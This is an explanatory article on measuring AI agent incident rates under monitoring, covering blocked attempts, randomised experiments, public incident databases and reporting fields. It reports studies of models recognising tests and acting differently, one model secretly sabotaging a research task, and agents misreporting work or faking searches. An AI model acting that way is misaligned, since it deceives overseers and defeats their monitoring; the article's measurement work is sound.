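The simplest way to estimate the effect of blocking is to record blocked attempts separately from incidents. The 7.75 assumes that every one of them would have succeeded. If only a share *q* would have, then

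unmonitored rate = 5.5 + 2.25 × *q*

Some blocked attempts are false alarms, and some agents would have stopped or failed anyway. The reviewers in the previous section judged that a fifth of stopped sessions would have ended in an incident, which puts *q* at 0.2 and the estimate at only 5.95.

The analyst must also avoid counting a session twice. If an agent tried again after a block and succeeded, the session is already among the 700. If this happened in 60 of the 300 sessions, she should add 240 incidents instead of 300, and the unmonitored rate would be 7.3.

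Recording attempts also shows whether a low incident rate comes from the model or from the people and software around it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* writes the expected loss from a decision as

chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average cost of the harm

In its invented example, a lender's model fails on 3% of 1,000 applications a month. With almost no human review, 85% of the failures get through, causing about 25 harmful decisions. When people must approve the larger loans, 15% get through, causing four or five. An analyst who saw only the harmful decisions might conclude that the model with more review was more than five times as reliable, although the two models are the same. In the company's browsing sessions, the failure rate is 10 attempts per 1,000, and 70% of the failures get through.

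This calculation assumes that oversight doesn't affect how often failures occur. *Quantifying Automation Risk* acknowledges that the assumption may fail, using the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. The firm's high level of automation may have discouraged careful testing. With AI agents, oversight could also make failures more common. Engineers who trust a monitor may give the agents it watches wider permissions. Attempts would then be more common in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, and the figure of 10 per 1,000 would be too high for unmonitored browsing.

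Blocking a command might also cause further misbehaviour in the same session. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, says that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. A blocked command may have a similar effect. If so, some of the attempts in the log happened only because an earlier command was blocked.

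### Users who know about the monitoring

People often change their behaviour when they think they are being observed (the Hawthorne effect). A customer who knows the company scans logs may give an agent narrower tasks, check its work more often, or not ask for something forbidden. None of these changes produces a blocked attempt. If customers make them in monitored sessions, the attempt rate there is lower than it would be without monitoring, and even 7.75 is too low.

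The incident rate can also fall because customers leave. Suppose that before monitoring began, 100,000 browsing sessions contained 1,000 incidents, and that a few careless customers accounted for 2,000 of the sessions and 300 of the incidents. If those customers move to another service when monitoring starts, the company is left with 700 incidents in 98,000 sessions. Its rate falls from 10 to 7.1 per 1,000, close to the 7.0 it would have reached if the customers had stayed and the monitor had blocked 300 incidents, but the departed customers' incidents may continue elsewhere. To measure the effect on total harm, an analyst would have to keep counting those incidents, which the company usually cannot do.

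Some users who leave a monitored service may run a model on their own machines. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trouble observing incidents. They also report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. That figure doesn't show how many users were leaving a monitored service, because cost and privacy are ordinary reasons to run a model locally.

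Users can face a similar choice within one product. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and API use, and say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. If the rates differ in the excluded conversations, this could be because different people use those settings or because the same people behave differently in them.

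### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

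The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found that a model in simulated scenarios misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. This comparison has its own selection problem, because those statements were not randomly assigned. The scenarios that looked most artificial may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the model's behaviour.

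Researchers can get around this by changing a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic found that inhibiting Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* used a similar technique on several open models and found a significant effect on safety that varied by model. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

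Another approach is to change only how a request is presented. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in several versions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests and 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer. That drop looks like a Hawthorne effect, but compliance was even lower, at 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant change.

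The same study found that the choice of measure can hide the effect. When a keyword search rather than a language model classified the answers, only one of the 140 changes was significant. In a separate experiment on 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model flatly refused 16.5% of the tasks framed as real and 10.7% of the same tasks framed as hypothetical. Its rate of clear compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Whether an analyst finds a sizeable change in safety therefore depends on whether they count refusals or compliance.

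A model could also behave worse if it believes it is being tested and therefore thinks the consequences aren't real. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory and gave them a research task they had reason to object to, running each model 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs, and only one other model did so, in a single run. Gemini also wrote most often that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show that the suspicion made any difference, and Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

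These experiments compared tests with real use, or one wording with another, but none compared monitored with unmonitored deployment. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in about one in 5,500 real conversations. Behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test may therefore be rare in ordinary use, although a model can recognise one without writing it down.

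The effect of monitoring also depends on whether the model receives anything different in monitored sessions. If a company scans stored logs overnight and nothing in the session refers to this, the model receives the same text whether or not anyone will scan it, so it can't behave differently in the sessions that the company happens to scan. It might act as if someone is always watching, but that would affect all sessions alike. A gap between monitored and unmonitored sessions can arise if the monitor interrupts the session, if the instructions mention it, or if monitored products look different in some other way. Test results therefore don't give the analyst a number to use for the effect part.

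### Switching intervention off at random

A randomised experiment can measure the effect of blocking without anyone having to guess which attempts would have succeeded. The company logs and scans every session, but in a random half the monitor only records what it would have blocked. Apart from chance, both halves contain the same mix of sessions, so the difference in their incident rates is the effect of blocking.

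With 50,000 browsing sessions in each half and the rates above, the company should expect 350 incidents where the monitor can block and 500 where it can't. The difference is 3 per 1,000 sessions, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 4.1 if incidents are independent. Customers who meet a block may try again in their next session, so it is safer to keep all of a customer's sessions in the same half, though this usually makes the estimate less precise.

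The experiment also requires the company to let about 150 incidents happen that it could have stopped. That may be acceptable if the customers have agreed and the damage is easy to undo, such as a deleted file that can be restored from a backup. It isn't acceptable if agents can empty bank accounts or break into the systems of people who haven't agreed to the experiment. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of blocking only on mild incidents, and the effect on severe ones may differ.

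For dangerous actions, the company can rerun the session in a simulation, as it could after an interruption. Williams and colleagues also argue for simulation when testing unreleased models, which could cause the harm being studied if they acted on live systems. Using coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, they had a language model make up the replies from an agent's tools. Another model then tried to tell the simulated continuation of a session from the real one. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Even if a simulation looks realistic to a model, that doesn't prove that an attempt that succeeds in it would have succeeded on the live system.

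Switching off only the blocking for half the customers doesn't measure deterrence, because both halves know that the company logs their sessions. To measure the effect of logging, the company would have to stop logging some customers and tell them so, but then it would have no logs of their sessions to search for incidents. Logging them in secret would break its promise. It could still compare the two groups on something it records for everyone, such as requests to restore a deleted database, as long as monitoring doesn't change how readily customers make those requests.

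Telling someone they are unwatched can affect their behavior, even when it's true. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) observes that the statement gives them information, which they may reasonably doubt. An experiment that tells a model or a customer "nobody is watching" therefore measures the response to being told. People or models that never thought about monitoring may behave differently.

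### Comparing before and after a roll-out

If a company can't randomise, it can compare incident rates before and after it introduces a monitor. It needs logs from the earlier period, because the monitor has no records from before it was introduced. A simple comparison also can't separate the monitor's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those months.

A *difference-in-differences* design takes the change in a group that got the monitor and subtracts the change in a group that didn't. Suppose the incident rate falls from 10 to 7 per 1,000 on newly monitored browsing servers, and from 10 to 9 on servers still waiting for the monitor, perhaps because of a software update. The monitor's estimated effect is then a reduction of 2 per 1,000 (3 minus 1). *Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests the same design for laws that require human oversight in some places earlier than in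 others.

The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the monitor. This is doubtful if the company started with servers that had just had a bad month, since their rate would probably have fallen anyway. Connecting servers in random order helps here too, as long as customers don't move between monitored and unmonitored servers.

Incident rates can also vary a lot for no obvious reason. Williams and colleagues compared rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour over time and found that the median variation was larger within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. Changes to the model's instructions during a deployment may explain part of this. An analyst who compares one week before the monitor's roll-out with one week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect. Comparing several weeks on each side, and including a group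 of servers without the monitor, would make this mistake less likely.

A change of model during the roll-out is harder to handle. Even if both groups of servers receive the new model on the same day, that model may make fewer attempts or respond differently to a block. The result would then average two effects, one of which belongs to a model the company no longer uses. The analyst should estimate the effect separately for each version and accept the wider intervals.

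### Carrying a result to another deployment

An incident rate that is correct for one deployment can be wrong for another, even if both use the same model. Where the main effect of monitoring is to block attempts, the rate elsewhere is

sum over kinds of session of (share of sessions) × (attempts per session) × (share of attempts that get through)

with all three taken from the new deployment. Suppose another operator uses the invented company's model and monitors everything, but 80% of its sessions are browsing and its monitor blocks only 10% of browsing attempts. If attempts are as common as at the first company, its rate is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 10 × 0.9, or 7.4 per 1,000. The first company would have had 3.4 with everything monitored.

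OpenAI has tested how well misbehaviour rates carry over to a new version of a model. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, had the newer one write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer than that assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8 of 11.

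The largest error was in forecasting the model's habit of using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and changes in what users asked for mattered less. With a perfect copy of the environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. An analyst who applies an old incident rate to a new model should therefore check the tools and blocking rules as carefully as the model.

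Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried to predict ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour from a different group of users. They had OpenAI's recent models answer about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with ChatGPT's actual rates. For the three newest models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of roughly 3 on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting completed work, than for the rest. Overlap was again the problem, because most of the volunteers' conversations were short chats and contained little of the use in which such failures occur.

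There is less evidence about applying one operator's findings to another. Matias and Zhang argue that risk judgements should consider how autonomously a system acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. All of these can differ between two companies that run identical models, and the companies may also define an incident differently.

| Carrying a rate to | What must hold | A way to check |
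|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The new model makes as many attempts on the same requests and responds to monitoring in the same way | Rerun a random sample of past requests with the tools and blocks now in use |
| Another customer group | Sessions of the same kind are equally risky, and every kind in the new group also occurs in the old one | Audit a random sample of the new group's sessions |
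| Another operator | Permissions, blocking rules and the definition of an incident match, or the analyst can adjust for the differences | Have both operators classify the same sessions |

If the analyst can't run these checks, she can widen the range as she would for unmonitored sessions. Allowing for a threefold error in either direction would turn the company's 4.3 per 1,000 into a range of 1.4 to 12.9. Since threefold was the average error for chat, a range for agents should be wider.

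## Interpret public incident counts when the number of uses is unknown

An analyst outside an AI company usually has only a public list of incidents. The list contains no incident-free sessions, so she can't calculate the incident rate among monitored sessions, which she would need for reweighting. She also can't tell whether a kind of use missing from the list had no incidents or had incidents that nobody reported.

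Rearranging the earlier formula for the recorded rate gives the count as a product of three numbers, none of which the list provides separately:

recorded incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

The last number covers the steps an incident must pass inside a company and several more outside it. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved and publish an account, and the database has to pick up that account. The invented figures below show four different reasons the count could double.

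| | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 20 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year, more use | 200 million | 20 | 5% | 200 |
| Second year, more dangerous systems | 100 million | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| Second year, more reporting | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, all three change | 500 million | 10 | 4% | 200 |

In the last row, each use has become half as dangerous, but there are two and a half times as many incidents. A prospective buyer would care about the danger per use, and someone planning a victims' helpline would care about the number of incidents.

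The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Incidents per use could have risen or fallen over that period, because the number of uses is unknown. Assuming the same share of incidents was reported each year, incidents per use fell by about half if use tripled, and rose by nearly 30% if use grew by 20%.

### How incidents reach the public databases

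The AI Incident Database gets most of its submissions from a small group of people. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up alerts or search for cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most had submitted one. If one of the busiest contributors stopped, the count could fall without any change in AI systems.

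When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, it held 962 incidents. By mid-2026 it had grown to 1,460, a little over 30 new entries a month, which is close to the 2025 average. The comparison is rough because editors also add incidents from earlier years.

The OECD monitor uses software instead of volunteers. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a language model classifies each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. Some of the incidents it lists are articles about general trends, which describe many cases or no particular case. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues screened the monitor's records again and merged those that duplicated incidents in two other databases. They kept 6,129 as separate incidents, although the monitor had listed 9,218 a few months earlier.

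Both databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to an identifiable person, especially if it is reported in English and involves a familiar consumer product. A chatbot telling a user something shocking is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Those affected may be unable to afford a lawsuit, and the company may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Since both databases draw on much the same news, a capture-recapture estimate based on their overlap would be a poor guide to the number of such cases.

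How an analyst treats individual entries can affect the count more than which database she uses. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only 1 and 3 cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database returned 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When a language model estimated how many people or conversations each of its entries covered, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

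### When a reporting bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals because, if the share of incidents reported stays constant over time, it cancels when counts are compared, as it did in the earlier comparison of recorded rates. This works only for a bias that multiplies the count.

Errors that *add* to the count don't cancel. Suppose a database gains 50 duplicate or mistaken entries every year, alongside 50 real incidents in the first year and 100 in the second. The yearly total rises from 100 to 150, so a doubling of real incidents looks like a 50% increase.

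The overall share of incidents that are reported can also change when the mix of incidents changes, even if reporting habits stay the same. Suppose journalists cover 20% of dramatic incidents and 1% of diffuse ones. In the first year, 1,000 dramatic and 9,000 diffuse incidents produce 200 + 90 = 290 records. In the second year, 2,000 dramatic and 8,000 diffuse incidents produce 400 + 80 = 480. The count rises by about two thirds, although 10,000 incidents happened in each year. Separate trends for dramatic and diffuse incidents would keep an analyst from mistaking this for a rise in total incidents, but the analyst would have to know which distinction matters.

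Dates can also make incident counts misleading. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. For 865 of them, they found no date on which the harm began, so they used the date listed in a database. With such dates, a burst of editing could make old incidents look new. Counts for the latest period are also usually incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues' software counts a period as complete after three months, which seems short for harms that first come to light in a lawsuit.

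### Separate estimates of harm and exposure

In Mengesha and colleagues' framework, the analyst first writes the question in a fixed form: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen in a given period? They call this form SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The first two parts define the exposure and the third defines the harm, so the analyst can't divide one group's incidents by another group's use without the mismatch being visible.

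She then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and ranks the evidence for each estimate.

| Tier | Evidence | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source measures the quantity | Reads the figure from the source |
| 2 | Several partial sources exist | Combines them into an estimate |
| 3 | No usable figures exist | Asks experts for a plausible range |
| 4 | The experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree | Abstains |

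Incident databases serve mainly as a minimum for harm. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result.

The result is one of four labels. A problem is *escalating* if harm per use is rising and use isn't falling, and *mitigating* if use is rising while harm per use falls or stays level. It is *concentrating* if use is falling but harm per use isn't, and *receding* if harm per use is falling and use isn't rising. "Mitigating" can be misleading because total harm can still grow quickly when use grows faster than safety improves.

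A question is *unclassifiable* under the framework if the evidence can't support any of the four. Mengesha and colleagues reached that answer for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Verizon's annual reports on data breaches show 117 breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Breaches made up 87% of the incidents recorded at large firms in the first year and 96% in the second. These percentages probably overstate how often attacks succeed, because large firms tend to deal with failed attacks themselves and call in Verizon's sources when data has leaked, which keeps the failed attacks out of the dataset.

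They also abstained on deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody counts the attempts that fail. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. An analyst could multiply the complaints by about 20 to account for unreported cases, but she would be assuming that victims of deepfakes complain at the same rate as victims of older frauds.

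### The self-harm case

In the framework's main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. Databases capture few of these conversations, so the estimates are based mostly on OpenAI's figures.

1. They estimated the number of weekly US users of all chatbots, from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They used ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users in the US and its share of web traffic to chatbots.
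2. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all chatbots in every month of both years.
3. From OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations of this kind, they inferred that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these rates to all chatbots too.

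| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

The classifier gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". To get these weights, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those margins. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The classifier counts the difference, about 68 percentage points, as classifiable and the rest as unclassifiable. The 31.6% is therefore a penalty for disagreement among the draws, not the chance that harm per conversation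 stayed level.

The draws treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, but both estimates start from the same number of conversations. If that number is too high by half in a given year, both estimates are too high by half and the error cancels in the ratio. The 2024 rate of 0.60 is the 60% from OpenAI's tests, and the 2025 rate of 0.33 is a use-weighted average of 60%, 20% and 8%. The apparent improvement therefore comes almost entirely from one company's tests of its own models. If those tests used unusually hard conversations, both rates are probably too high, and the ratio holds only if the newer models improved as much on ordinary conversations.

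The *total* number of harmful conversations depends more on the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI measured once, near the end of the period. If only half that share of users had such conversations in 2024, the number of harmful ones rose from 1.2 million to 4 million, a factor of 3.3 instead of 1.7.

### Extending one company's figures to its competitors

ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so the assumption that its competitors resemble it became more important. An analyst can recalculate the ratio under other assumptions, using 75% as ChatGPT's share for 2024 and 65% for 2025.

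| Assumption about other chatbots | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| They match ChatGPT in both years | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| They stay at 60% undesired responses and never improve | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| They stay at 60%, and their users have such conversations five times as often | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| They worsen from 45% to 60%, and their users have such conversations five times as often | 0.51 | 0.53 |

If other chatbots' users are no more likely to have these conversations, it would be hard for those chatbots' responses to reverse the improvement. Even if they had given no undesired responses in 2024, the overall ratio would have risen only if they gave such responses more than two thirds of the time in 2025.

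There is some reason to take the last row seriously. Companion apps such as Character.AI tend to agree with users, and many of their users are teenagers. Most of the well-known suicide cases allegedly involving chatbots also concern teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that treating all platforms and ages alike may hide such differences, and suggest separate analyses. Google, whose Gemini has the second-largest share, had published no comparable figures by May 2026. The case supports a fairly confident claim that ChatGPT improved on OpenAI's tests, a weaker claim about US chatbots as a whole, and very little about companion apps.

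### Incidents against use across the industry

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to compare incidents with use for all frontier AI. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several co-authors work for insurers. Their incident index averages four series: AI Incident Database entries, OpenAI's moderation figures, Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the volume of text models processed, and companies' spending on model access.

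From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.8 and the usage index by a factor of 19, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the result leaving out each series, and each pair of series, in turn. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, and the exception had very little data for 2023.

These checks show that no single series produced the fall, but they can't detect a bias that affects most of the series at once, such as declining reporting. The ratio measures incidents per use multiplied by the share of incidents that reach the data, so it would also have fallen by 80% if that share had dropped from 10% to 2% while the systems stayed equally dangerous. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers individual AI failures less as they become routine, and that this outweighs the effect of greater public attention to AI.

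Their one comparison within a single company gives a much smaller fall. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 from 2024 to 2025 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by about an eighth. This figure has the opposite problem, since a company that improves its detection will take more action against the same amount of misuse. Moderation counts also include harm that the company prevented. Trout and colleagues call their finding directional and say it doesn't establish the absolute level of risk.

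### Why driverless cars are easier

US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, so the share of these crashes that is reported should be high and fairly stable. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, compared with 58.6% in the chatbot case.

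Total miles can be hard to find even for driverless cars, which Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the one AI field where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist. Mengesha and colleagues had to combine a trade association's totals, which didn't match calendar years, with two milestones that the driverless-car company Waymo had posted on X. They estimated that Waymo had driven about 170 million miles by the end of 2025. They had two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and used the average. With 49%, the industry drove about 234 million miles in 2025 and the rate is 4.4 incidents per million miles. With 68%, it drove about 137 million miles and the rate is 7.5. Both rates are lower than the 2024 rate, so only the size of the improvement is uncertain.

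The comparison would be invalid if regulators changed which crashes companies must report. It also doesn't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because that would require comparing similar crashes on similar roads for both.

Santoro, who has advised a joint project of the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, argues that most other fields lack even an agreed unit of exposure. For deepfakes, the unit could be a file generated, a person who sees a fake or a situation in which one could do harm. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but nobody counts the decisions that AI affects.

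In health care, Santoro distinguishes three possible denominators: AI outputs, recommendations to which a clinician responds, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital records 20 adverse events in a year with 1,000,000 outputs, 50,000 recommendations and 10,000 encounters. The rate is 0.02 per 1,000 outputs, 0.4 per 1,000 recommendations or 2 per 1,000 encounters. All three are correct, but an analyst who used outputs for one hospital and encounters for another could report a hundredfold difference between identical hospitals. None of these rates shows whether AI caused the harm, since some patients would have had the same outcome without it. Santoro also wants separate rates for different groups of patients, because one group's risk can be much higher than the overall rate.

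### What drug-safety reports can show without a denominator

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of data for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in reports of suspected side effects, but the system doesn't record how many people took the drug without problems.

Researchers have measured the under-reporting of drug side effects by looking for them systematically in a group of patients and checking how many had been reported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 such studies found that a median of 94% had gone unreported, with the middle half of the studies between 82% and 98%. At 82%, each report represents about 6 side effects, and at 98% it represents 50. An analyst who knows only that under-reporting is severe therefore can't tell what to multiply her count by.

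Regulators instead use *disproportionality analysis* to check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The figures here are invented.

| | Reports of liver injury | Other reports | All reports | Liver injury as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is 3.0 ÷ 0.5, or 6. The number of patients cancels because if twice as many people take a drug, reports of all its side effects double. A general reluctance to report problems with that drug also cancels, as long as it affects all side effects equally.

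The number of patients cancels, so you can't work out each patient's risk from the ratio. Suppose doctors reported 5% of liver injuries, so the true number was 600. The table would be the same whether 20,000 or 10 million people took the drug, but the share of them who had a liver injury would be 3% in the first case and 0.006% in the second.

The ratio can also change while the number of liver injuries stays the same. If a new coating eliminates 700 reports of nausea, liver injury makes up 30 of 300 reports and the ratio rises to 20. If a newspaper story makes doctors three times as likely to report liver injuries from this drug, liver injury makes up 90 of 1,060 reports and the ratio is about 17. So regulators treat a high ratio as a *signal*, a reason to look at the individual cases and set up a study with a known number of patients.

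An AI analyst could substitute products for drugs and kinds of failure for side effects. If 3% of the records about one coding agent involved deleted files, compared with 0.5% of the records about all other systems, that would be a good reason to examine the agent's permissions, but it wouldn't show that the agent deletes files often. Neither Mengesha and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues tests this method on AI incidents, and it could easily produce false signals because a few publishers supply so many of the AI records.

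### Who publishes the records

Kumar and colleagues examined how much individual publishers affected their registry of agent incidents. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of its records, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm. The share involving real harm rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues warn that these aren't corrected estimates, since removing the most active publishers doesn't make the others a random sample.

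The registry's records also don't show whether autonomy makes harm more likely, because the mix of record types differs by level of autonomy. Real harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of records about fully autonomous agents. But vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which seldom involve harm, made up 76 of the 83 assistant records and only 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in all 4 assistant cases and in 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of record types, using the whole registry, the share of records with real harm ranged only from 34% to 45%. Some of the groups behind those figures contain one or two records, so the narrow range doesn't rule out an effect of autonomy.

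Companies add little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues searched the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the 1,901 incidents and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. In half the cases, the filings before and after the incident didn't mention even the general type of risk. Filings covered about two thirds of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, perhaps because these harms seldom cost the company money.

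These percentages describe incidents that had already reached the news. Allmendinger and colleagues note that their databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The study therefore can't show what share of incidents companies disclose when no journalist has found them, and an analyst would need that share to turn a public count into a rate.

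## Collect reports that can support later conclusions

Public incident reports rarely contain the information needed for the methods described so far. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has compiled 59 public cases of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. Fuller descriptions would help investigators, but estimating a rate also requires information about the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

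### Eight fields for a minimum report

A company could supply most of those facts as totals, without releasing transcripts. It first has to state what it counts as a session and as an incident, because totals based on different definitions can't be compared. It then needs eight fields.

| Field | What an analyst can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Sessions of each kind | Turn a count of incidents into a rate |
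| Monitored sessions of each kind | Reweight the incidents, or work out how wide the bounds should be |
| Reasons the rest went unmonitored, with a count for each | Judge whether unmonitored sessions resemble monitored ones |
| Flagging rules and the date they last changed | Tell a change in the agents from a change in the monitor |
| Sessions flagged and sessions investigated | Estimate how many incidents are in flagged sessions that nobody opened |
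| Audit results, sample sizes and how software drew the samples | Estimate the detection rate and the unmonitored rate |
| Blocked attempts | Estimate what would happen without the monitor |
| Model version | Decide whether the result applies to the model now in use |

The company should group sessions by something it knows about every session, such as which tools and permissions the agent had. It should also count each reason that sessions went unmonitored separately, because an unfinished roll-out and a customer's refusal call for different assumptions.

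Each incident record should also include the dates when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the company told anyone. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a Guardian article, OpenAI learned of this in August and notified the government in mid-September. An analyst with only the September date would put the incident in the wrong quarter and couldn't tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

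### A filled-in report

The invented company's page might look like this. It includes the 50,000 browsing sessions whose contracts forbid logging. Because of those contracts, the second audit could use only the other 350,000 unmonitored sessions.

**Agent incident report, 1 January to 31 December 2025**

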